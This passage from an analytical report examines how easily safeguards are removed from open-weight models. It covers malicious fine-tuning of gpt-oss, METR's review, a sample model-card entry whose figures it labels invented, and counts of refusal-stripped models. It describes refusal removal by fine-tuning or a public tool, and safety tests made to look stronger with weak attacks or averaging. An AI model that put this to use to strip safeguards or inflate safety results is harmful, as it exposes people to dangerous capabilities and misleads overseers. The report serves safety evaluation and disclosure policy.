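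The ten-thousand-step result applies to particular attacks, and a releaser might want a guarantee. In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published a proof that removing information cannot provide such a guarantee by itself, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Domenic Rosati led this work and, before it, the development of Representation Noising.

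The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If a model's weights have zero mutual information with a harmful dataset, they reveal nothing about its contents. Such a model may still learn the material quickly, because two sets of weights can produce identical answers and contain the same information yet learn at different speeds. Any guarantee based on information alone must therefore hold for the fastest learner among them. Rosati and colleagues construct an artificial model that has zero information by two different measures and recovers the capability in a single training step, so zero information cannot guarantee that recovery will take more than one step.

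Rosati and colleagues also tested two of the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the questions used in training, and the strictly filtered one reached 58.5%. Rosati and colleagues then applied a change to the filtered model that took little compute and did not alter its answers. With this change, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A similar change to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

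Rosati and colleagues at one point describe the original tamper resistance as simply an artefact of how the weights represent the model. Their later conclusion, limited to these runs and this budget, is better supported. They ran each attack only three times, and on questions held back from training the altered filtered model reached 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%, though the margins of error overlap. Their proof doesn't depend on these runs. It shows that filtering the training data is not enough to conclude that recovery will be slow, so a releaser that has filtered its data still has to attack the model and report what happened.

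### An entry for the model card

The safe industry has a format for this kind of report. Qi and colleagues describe the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, and people don't take it as a guarantee that the safe can't be opened.

A model card could do the same in a few lines. The entry below is for the hypothetical model with 60% accuracy, and all its figures are invented.

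| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Methods tested | Fine-tuning on harmful data; fine-tuning on harmless data; one method that removes refusals without training |
| Methods not tested | Attacks on the model while it runs; merging with another model; connecting a search tool |
| Budget | $0 to $1,000 of rented computing per method, up to 10,000 steps and 320,000 examples; 40 attempts at each level, worst result reported |
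| Harmful requests answered | 5% as released; 14% after fine-tuning on harmless data; 55% after $20 of malicious fine-tuning; 95% after $200 and after $1,000 |
| Capability kept | At least 90% of the general-knowledge score in every result counted |
| Dangerous knowledge | 60% on the test before and after removal; 35% for a similar model trained without the material |
| Safety gap | 0.54 uncorrected; 0.35 with the 35% baseline as the floor |
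| Tested by | The releaser's own staff; an outside laboratory repeated the tests up to $200 |
| Date and version | November 2026, full-size release only |

The entry states the attack budget in money, steps and examples so that readers can compare it with other results. The budget includes failed attempts, since the re-test of TAR showed that repeating an attack can be enough to succeed. With only one run per attack, the result would depend on luck as well as on the model's resistance.

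The fourth row describes a curve in words. A small releaser could publish it in this form, and a larger one could plot it. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, explain why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough. A model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses resists tampering much better than one that fails at step 50, but the two look the same at step 500. When they tested models every 100 steps, they also found that safety declined unevenly and sometimes recovered for a while. An attacker can keep the weights from any step, so each figure on the curve should be the worst result up to that budget.

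The entry needs to identify who ran the tests because developers and outsiders have often reached different results. The developer's staff can still do most of the testing before release, when nobody else has the weights. If an outside laboratory repeated even part of it, the results would show whether the developer had seriously tried to remove the safeguards.

The date matters because attacks improve while the downloaded weights stay the same. Rosati and colleagues' paper appeared about 14 months after O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to 10,000 steps. A card that still gave the earlier result without a date would have seemed just as reliable after the new paper as before it.

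This entry would describe how easily safeguards can be removed. It wouldn't replace an estimate of what experts could do with the model without its safeguards, which was the purpose of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

### How the entry could mislead

The easiest way to make a safeguard look hard to remove is to test it with a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues deliberately included a weakened attack in their tests because the developers of several defences had designed them with weaker attackers in mind. Under this attack, a defence called Booster, with its settings tuned for the test, reduced a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned in this way kept the score below 0.82. A releaser could truthfully report the 0.07 score. A specialist could tell only from the budget row that the test had been too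 easy, and a clinic would have no way to judge the result.

Testing only one kind of attack causes a similar problem. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that research on tamper resistance has concentrated on fine-tuning, although people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or its internal state with far fewer resources. The choice of attack also matters among those that involve training. One of Hossain and colleagues' nine attacks produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, so a releaser that left it out would probably have overstated its model's resistance. The row for untested methods doesn't remove this problem, but it lets readers see it.

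Averaging accuracy across attacks hides the attack that works. If 25 attacks leave a model at 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, and one restores it to 70%, the average is 26.7%. That looks like a successful defence, but an attacker will use the one that worked. Qi and colleagues make this criticism of the original TAR result. Of the 28 adversaries in the version they examined, 20 used the same approach on the same biology dataset with different settings. Counting these as separate adversaries made the test look broader than it was, and averaging the results hid the failures.

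A more elaborate single score doesn't solve this. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by general capability at each point of an attack and add up the results over time, which they call the tamper resistance integral. Its clear benefit is that a model can't score well by becoming useless. TAR came last of the 11 models they tested, with 0.145, because its general capability collapsed. But if all the questions have four options, a model that guessed every answer would get 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, or about 0.19 overall. That is higher than TAR's score and not far below the 0.194 of the smallest Llama model they tested. They also used only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between 0.321 for one defended Llama model and 0.316 for an undefended one means very little. The integral can help researchers compare defences under identical attacks, but readers of a model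 card couldn't tell from it whether a low score came from weak safeguards or a weak model.

A $20 removal cost does not predict whether most copies will have their safeguards removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the main concern. A low removal cost may not matter much for a small model with little dangerous knowledge. The knowledge row and its baseline let a reader distinguish such a model from a large one whose safeguards are just as cheap to remove but which has far more dangerous knowledge.

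A clinic about to fine-tune the model mainly needs the result for harmless fine-tuning, which in the invented entry is the rise from 5% to 14%. Most of the other figures are of little use to it because it isn't planning an attack. A releaser that tested only malicious attacks could fill in every other row and still leave the clinic believing that the removal of safeguards didn't concern it.

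## Estimating what the model can do at worst

A releaser can't determine what a model could do for an attacker from its refusal score, which can be badly misleading, or from knowing that someone can remove its refusals for $200. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on detailed questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which it estimated that human experts score about 20%. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology, and that copy scored higher than the experts.

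The 0% holds only for the unmodified model. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, the study behind these figures, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI make this objection to earlier releases. They write that the developers of Llama 3 and Gemma estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. They instead use malicious fine-tuning, in which the releaser acts as the attacker and trains its own model further to find its worst-case capability.

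A test of this kind shows what one team got out of the model in the time it had, so the result is an upper bound only for attackers weaker than that team. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on what someone could extract from the weights. OpenAI more accurately describes its own cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds, since better tools or techniques could raise them substantially.

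### The attacker OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a large computing budget (they suggest seven figures in dollars). The attacker can do a lot of further training but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this attacker, the researchers used OpenAI's system for training its own reasoning models, which relies on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

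Most tampering research assumes a budget of tens or hundreds of dollars, which is enough to remove refusals. A larger budget matters for a second kind of attack, which trains the model to be better at dangerous tasks than it was at release. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for ordinary science or security work could also improve these abilities by accident.

A seven-figure budget is close to the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reports that training took 2.1 million hours of processor time, which would be about $4 million at $2 an hour. The imagined attacker must therefore be limited mainly by a lack of expertise and data, and an attacker who had both might not need gpt-oss at all.

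In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's danger threshold, called High, if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No novice could run Wallace and colleagues' attack, which they treat as an upper bound on what a novice could gain. The attack is still relevant to novices because one skilled team can modify a model and republish it for everyone else.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated or inconsistent, and that they should specify the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register an analysis plan before a trial. Zhang describes an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI covered skill and money well and gave some information about specialist data, but it did not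 state how long the attacker would have. This omission matters because an attacker could improve on OpenAI's result mostly by trying for longer.

### The biology results

Wallace and colleagues worked only on the larger gpt-oss model. They first used one more round of reinforcement learning to bring its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, without lowering its score on a difficult science exam. They then trained it on specialist biology material and on using a web browser, because browsing had substantially improved earlier OpenAI models on the same kind of test.

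They compared the modified model with four others. One was a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below High. The other three were open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
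| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |

The modified model was good at answering questions but weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. It scored below the experts on both tests of finding errors, even after extra training on that skill. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High.

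The one-point lead over o3 is not reliable. Wallace and colleagues used a version from shortly before release, while OpenAI used the final version for the model card and found o3 ahead on this test. A one-point difference has no practical importance, but the two documents came out together and give different results, which a reader of only one would miss.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, also tested the modified model with OpenAI. On its four sets of questions, the model performed about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. In SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual attacks, the model ranked above DeepSeek's and below o3.

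OpenAI also examined whether filtering the training data had helped. Before pretraining, it had cut several biology-related collections roughly in half. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues took o4-mini, a closed model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and removed its refusals too. The two models scored about the same in both biology and general science, so the filtering had no visible effect.

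This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering worked well. They removed every document their filter caught, while OpenAI left about half of the text in place, which may be plenty to learn from. The amount of data filtered probably explains most of the difference, and Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit it. The comparison is also imprecise because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain little by training the model on the missing text, but they didn't try this, and they list it among their limitations as a step that might raise the model's capability further.

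### The cybersecurity results

Training the model to attack computer systems achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The trained model did slightly better on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The trained model scored 3 percentage points below o3 when each had 12 attempts at every challenge.

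They also tested the models in five simulated computer networks that they would expect a security professional to break into. Without hints, no model succeeded in any of them.

The reasons for these scores matter more than the scores themselves, because they indicate whether another attacker would do better. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. In 74% of attempts, the trained model didn't try to use its browser, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model ran out of time, misused its tools or abandoned a good approach too early, and had little to do with security. Three other techniques for improving its performance added at most four points each.

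An attacker can also try again. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That is feasible for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system are likely to attract attention.

### What METR could see

Before the release, OpenAI asked SecureBio, security researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, to review the method. In October 2025, METR published an account of its review. It had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR reports that the approval process did not change its conclusions. However, a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft was removed because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

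OpenAI first gave METR an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the modified model at work. But the results in the draft and the transcripts came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had used to rehearse the method. The reviewers could also question the researchers, for one hour according to OpenAI. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days.

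METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six and partly addressed the other. METR's table lists eight of the 17 as implemented, though its text repeats OpenAI's figure of nine. OpenAI improved the study by correcting a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' performance, adding the training on errors in laboratory procedures, stating its assumptions about the attacker, and separating the questions that the model refused from those it couldn't answer. It turned down some of its reviewers' requests, including one to use a stronger set-up of tools in every test, because it expected little gain from full reruns.

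The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI wrote that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

This omission is more serious than the others because "below High" is the study's main conclusion. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores on three of four biology tests, so o3's classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, ProtocolQA. One reviewer advised OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds, but OpenAI kept it because it considered the test a unique safety signal. People outside OpenAI can check that the modified gpt-oss fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA, but not whether the model would have counted as High if it had passed.

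METR could not conclude that the release was safe, and it does not claim to. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of publishing the weights. OpenAI had not asked it to judge whether the thresholds were valid, or to consider anyone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A company could do this without bad intentions, and letting people produce derivatives is one of the main reasons to release weights.

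### How far to trust the estimate

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the open models used for comparison. This mostly works against OpenAI, because an attacker could improve Kimi K2 as well. The comparison therefore underestimates the rivals and overstates how much gpt-oss added. Where an unmodified rival already matched the modified gpt-oss, the case that the release added little is strong. The exception is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat the other open models both before and after modification. Without fine-tuning the rivals, nobody can tell whether they would have caught up.

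A second problem is that the attackers worked for the company that wanted to release the model. An employee who finds nothing alarming has less reason to keep trying than a real attacker. But few outsiders had a comparable training system, and before release nobody else had the weights. SecureBio's tests were a partial check on the scores, but they couldn't establish whether a different team would have made a more dangerous model. OpenAI published only an outline of its method and kept the modified weights.

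Z.AI's experience a year later suggests that a different team might have. Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another test of attack skills, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours, up from 29. Z.AI adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

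GLM-5.2's weights were already public. An attacker with Z.AI's resources could in principle have made the same improvement to them, so a worst-case estimate for GLM-5.2 should have been at least as high as GLM-5.3's scores. Z.AI hasn't published what the training cost, but it was probably far more than most attackers could afford. Still, the contrast with gpt-oss is large. OpenAI expected little from extra training because gpt-oss had already had so much of it for general tasks. The gain evidently depends on how much a model has left to learn, so a releaser can't assume the gpt-oss result applies to its own model.

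Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins that measure what the model knows, whereas the threshold concerns what a novice could do with its help, and better training wouldn't fix this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which 527 people without specialist knowledge wrote attack plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 67 specialists evaluated them against separate criteria. This is much closer to OpenAI's question, but it is slow and expensive. The developer in that study responded to the results by adding safety training and updating its content filter, but neither step would hold against someone who has a model's weights.

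### Marginal risk and its expiry date

OpenAI argued for releasing gpt-oss on the grounds that the model stayed below the High threshold even after malicious fine-tuning, and that it added little to what people could already download. The second argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. Marginal risk is reasonable to consider, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. Zhang warns that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

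The baseline changed while OpenAI was assessing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out too late for SecureBio's assessment, so OpenAI ran further comparisons itself. According to its model card, the two newer models were competitive with the modified gpt-oss, so releasing the gpt-oss weights would add less to what open-weight models could already do than it would have a few weeks earlier.

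In cybersecurity the baseline has since moved much faster. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at the time. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 reached 32% in July 2026, according to TechInformed, and GLM-5.3 reached 54% in August. A model that scored 50% would have doubled the best open score in early July but added nothing by September, even though its weights and what an attacker could do with them had not changed.

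One weakness of using marginal risk to justify release is that the least cautious releaser sets the baseline for everyone else. Small increases can also add up. If ten releases in a row each score three points higher than the last, each developer can truthfully claim a small marginal risk, but together the releases raise the best open score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues make this argument against relying on their own method alone, and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release.

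The finding that gpt-oss added little has become more reliable over time, because stronger open models have overtaken it. The estimate of its worst case has become less reliable, because attackers now have better tools to combine with it than OpenAI had in 2025. If a model card gives only one of these findings, without a date, readers can't tell whether that finding has become more or less reliable.

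### Inkling's conclusion without scores

Thinking Machines Lab tested refusal-suppressed variants of Inkling and concludes in the model card that the model presented no risk of material uplift beyond what other open-weight models already offer, but it publishes no scores for the variants. The company's longer post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, came out after both Inkling models and is better in several ways. There the company states plainly that refusals can't count as a durable safeguard in an open-weight release. It describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests, then testing them on weapons and cyberattacks. It also names the four outside organisations that tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI for weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research for deception and sabotage.

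Thinking Machines still reports only its conclusions, that the modified variants "did not provide new uplift" and "remained comparable to existing open-weight models". It doesn't name those models, describe the attacker's budget or give any scores. Without scores, readers can't tell whether "comparable" means two points behind the strongest open model or five points ahead of it.

The study also appears to have been narrower than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the variants to comply, but doesn't mention trying to make them better at dangerous tasks. It reports that removing refusals "did not reveal substantially greater capability", which is roughly what one would expect, since removing refusals doesn't teach a model any biology. The post calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but the company sells the model as a base for customisation, so the worst case surely includes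 customisation by someone with specialist data. The company writes that it considered whether Inkling's capacity for customisation made harmful capability easier to use, but it gives no separate finding on this.

The conclusion may still be right. Inkling was behind several other open models on general benchmarks, and four outside organisations found nothing alarming. But readers have to take the conclusion on trust, whereas with gpt-oss they can find the tests on which that model did best and ask about those. The company has promised a more detailed framework covering evaluations and the conditions under which it would stop. Publishing the scores it already has would be quicker and, for Inkling, more useful.

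### From an estimate to a decision

Unlike most of a model card, a worst-case estimate justifies the releaser's own decision to release the model. A warning that safeguards can fail leaves the deployer to deal with that risk, but if the worst-case estimate is careless, the releaser can't easily blame a deployer such as a clinic.

For gpt-oss, the estimate supported a full release. OpenAI has written that the results contributed to its decision, which also drew on other evidence.

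Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model* (2026). Only selected security partners had access during that time. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on 28 August under a new licence instead of the permissive MIT licence used for GLM-5.2.

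The new licence restricts very little. People may run the model themselves, fine-tune it and use it commercially. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), only organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service must undergo a security review. Such companies are among the least likely to misuse it. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it won't be able to control how people modify or use the model once the weights are public.

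Staging a release gives defenders a head start. In July, the UK AI Security Institute warned that defenders had only a "short window to prepare" before the strongest cyber capabilities might become available without safeguards (quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, 2026). Z.AI says its models have already found more than 2,400 security flaws, and partners who fix flaws early are safer when attackers get the same tool. But the delay doesn't change what the model can do at worst unless testers find a problem and the releaser changes the model. Z.AI's card contains neither the results of the two-week evaluation nor any test with the safeguards removed, so readers can't tell whether the delay led to any change.

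How much this matters depends on how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, and opinions differ. Three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, president of the competing company OpenAI, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article offers Kimi K3 as a sign that the alarm may be exaggerated. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American government institutes ran before that model's weights were due to be released. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

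That is reassuring about Kimi K3. It is much weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which scored 54% on the same benchmark against Kimi K3's 32%, and no evidence of what either model could do after malicious fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly higher than the leading closed models on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8% for Claude Fable 5. In a framework that Z.AI co-wrote three months later, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for releases that exceed the closed frontier. By that standard, Z.AI should have published more.

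The remaining option is to withhold the weights, which is the only decision a developer can reverse, since it can publish them later. Thinking Machines points out that a model that is too risky to release today may become less risky as defences improve. It suggests that, in the meantime, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers fine-tune the model there, where the developer can monitor use and close accounts. Thinking Machines sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the argument is sound.

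Withholding the weights is also the hardest decision for outsiders to evaluate. A company that never publishes them has no model card in which to explain why, and it can cite safety to hide commercial motives. A published threshold would help here as much as it would for a release, because outsiders could check whether the company applied its rule or made one up.

### The minimum to publish

A worst-case estimate can be short, as long as readers can see who the imagined attacker was, what the test found and what would change the conclusion. The table lists seven items and how OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab handled each.

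| What to publish | gpt-oss | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's skill, money, data and time | All except time | None |
| The type of attack: removing refusals, adding dangerous skills, or both | Both | Removing refusals; no mention of adding skills |
| Scores before and after, with margins of error | Yes | No |
| The models used for comparison, and whether they had the same treatment | Named; not fine-tuned | "Existing open-weight models" |
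| The threshold that would have stopped the release | Described in words; the scores that count are secret | No |
| Who checked the work, and what they could see | Yes, with METR's own account | Names and areas of testing, with overall conclusions |
| The date, and what would make the releaser repeat the test | Date only | Date of the model only |

Most of this is easy to disclose once a releaser has run the test, since naming the comparison models and describing the attacker takes only a few sentences. Publishing the threshold is harder because it commits the company in advance, which is also why it is useful. For companies that need to adjust their thresholds as tests change, METR suggests sharing each update publicly or with outside reviewers before the evaluation that will use it.

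A small releaser can't spend a million dollars attacking its own model. It can still remove the refusals cheaply, run public tests of dangerous knowledge, and state that it didn't try to add skills. An estimate based on a modest attacker is acceptable if the releaser describes the attacker honestly, and far better than claiming "no material uplift".

The last item needs a trigger as well as a date. For the worst case, the trigger could be a new attack method that clearly beats the one the releaser used. For marginal risk, it could be the releaser's next model, which the releaser should compare with both current open models and those available a year earlier. The older baseline would reveal a gradual increase in risk that comparisons with only the latest models would miss.

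The releaser should also explain the limits of the conclusion to non-specialists. "Did not reach High capability" refers to biological weapons and cyberattacks. A developer at a clinic who reads that phrase in a model card could easily conclude that the model is safe in general, although the tests didn't measure whether it will suggest a dangerous dose to a patient.

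## Deciding how much to publish about safeguard removal

Suppose a model card states that removing the model's refusals took $200 of rented computing. A clinic could learn from this that it needs a filter, but an attacker could also learn that $200 is enough. OpenAI raised this worry about its own study of gpt-oss, since describing how it modified the model also informs adversaries. If attackers can follow such descriptions, a releaser that documents removal candidly could contribute to the harm it warns about.

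That depends on how much detail the releaser gives. It can describe removal at four levels:

- The fact: anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.
- The cost: in the releaser's tests, removal took a certain amount of money, time or training.
- The type of method: fine-tuning on harmful data worked, for example, and some other approach failed.
- The recipe: code, settings and data that another person could run, or the modified weights themselves.

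The clinic gains most from knowing that the safeguards can be removed, because it then stops treating refusals as a permanent part of the product. A figure for the cost of removal lets it compare models. The type of method matters to the clinic only if its own work resembles that method, as when it trains a model on appointment letters. The clinic has no use for the recipe, since it can protect patients from the model without removing the safeguards itself.

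Attackers, by contrast, gain more as the disclosure becomes more detailed. Most of them already know that safeguards can be removed. A cost figure might encourage a hesitant attacker or help one choose between models. Naming the type of method shortens the search for one that works, and a recipe lets attackers remove safeguards without the skill to work out a method themselves.

Researchers who check safety claims need as much detail as attackers do, which complicates the decision about how much to publish. Because Qi and colleagues had the model and its developers' attack code, they could show that the TAR defence was weaker than reported.

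### Who learns something new

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. An attacker benefits only if they have enough skill to use the research but not enough to find the same thing without it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone. Defenders benefit if an adequate defence exists and they can put it in place. The form of publication also matters. A finished tool requires much less of its user than an insight does, and code and trained weights fall in between.

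An experienced machine-learning engineer would gain little from a model card at any of the four levels. Someone who has never run a model can do nothing with the knowledge that fine-tuning worked, but could probably follow instructions for a finished tool. Describing a type of method would therefore newly enable a fairly small group to misuse a model, namely people with some programming skill and little knowledge of the research. Publishing a recipe would widen that group to almost anyone with a computer.

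### What happened when people published software flaws

Computer-security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about disclosure from that debate. Unlike AI researchers, security researchers have measured what happens after publication.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on 14 decoy computers in nine periods between November 2002 and December 2003. They matched the attacks to 328 randomly chosen flaws. Publishing a flaw that had no fix added an average of 0.74 attacks per machine per day, and releasing a fix for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Both estimates are rough, about twice their standard errors, and only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks.

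The results also depended on the method. In a regression that allowed for lasting differences between flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and the release of a fix was associated with an increase of 0.17. One explanation is that attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication when a flaw was published with its fix, and 40 days after when it was published without one.

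*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitraş that found a larger effect. The study covered 18 flaws that attackers had been using in secret, and the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times once the flaws became public.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese technology firms without access, and fixed them as quickly as before.

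Mosk separates public exploit code (a working demonstration of how to use a flaw) from actual attacks. The number of the group's flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds compared with other large firms outside China. The number that attackers used within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. He suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws, so more public exploit code doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate increase in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling.

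### Where the comparison fails

The usual case for publishing software flaws depends on people fixing them. Arora and colleagues describe an attacker's prospects with a short formula:

> expected successful attacks = k × n × (1 − θ)

Here k is the number of attacks, n is the share of machines that have the flaw, and θ is the share of those machines that users have patched. If someone launches 100 attacks, half of all machines have the flaw and nobody has patched it, about 50 attacks succeed. Once 80% of users have installed the fix, about 10 do. Publication makes more attackers aware of the flaw, but it also leads vendors to write fixes and users to install them. Publication helps overall if θ rises fast enough to offset the extra attacks.

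For a model that people have already downloaded, θ stays at zero. The releaser can't send a fix to those copies, and a person who wants a model without refusals wouldn't install one. The attacker also runs the model on their own machine, so n is effectively 1, and no precaution a clinic takes will protect anyone from a stranger's copy with its safeguards removed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 59 software flaws whose recorded fix came after recorded exploitation, with a median gap of 7.6 days. Those dates are imprecise, but downloaded weights have no fix date.

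Publishing instructions for removing safeguards lacks the main benefit that publishing flaws has in software, which is a good reason not to publish them. It is a much weaker reason not to disclose that safeguards can be removed. A software flaw is usually secret until someone publishes it, but attackers have known for years that a model's refusals can be removed. Deployers may not know this, and they can still protect their own products. For example, a clinic can install a filter to protect its patients from its own chatbot, even if strangers remove the safeguards from their copies of the model.

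There is also less evidence of misuse for models than for software. Mosk could count attacks on software because security firms and government agencies catalogue them, but nobody records what people at home ask a model whose safeguards have been removed. If researchers found no increase in harm after a releaser published instructions for removing them, that would be less reassuring than the same finding about software.

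### What anyone can already find

In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested models whose safeguards had been removed (Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The Financial Times used a free tool from GitHub to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Stripped models responded to prompts involving biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

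Counts of stripped models differ because researchers count different things:

| Who counted | What they counted on Hugging Face | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Stripped models, among more than 700,000 hosted models | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Repositories linked to safeguard removal, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | Original stripped models within that total | 3,471 |
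| Transformer | Models tagged as stripped, July 2026 | More than 6,500 |

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) is a study of how criminals use AI models whose safeguards have been removed. The last figure comes from an article by Chris Stokel-Walker, published in the AI publication Transformer on 11 November 2026. It doesn't imply a decline, because not everyone who uploads such a model tags it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has the most useful evidence on the difference between knowing how to remove safeguards and having a tool to do it. Researchers described the underlying method in 2024, and the tool appeared in November 2025. In the 22 months before the tool, people uploaded about 89 original models a month with their safeguards removed. In the next four and a half months they uploaded about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640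 to more than 1,055.

The tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of original stripped models in the first quarter of 2026. If that share held throughout, people using other methods were making about 155 a month, still well above 89. Some of those models may have been made with the tool but not labeled. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort the repositories and did not check its decisions by hand.

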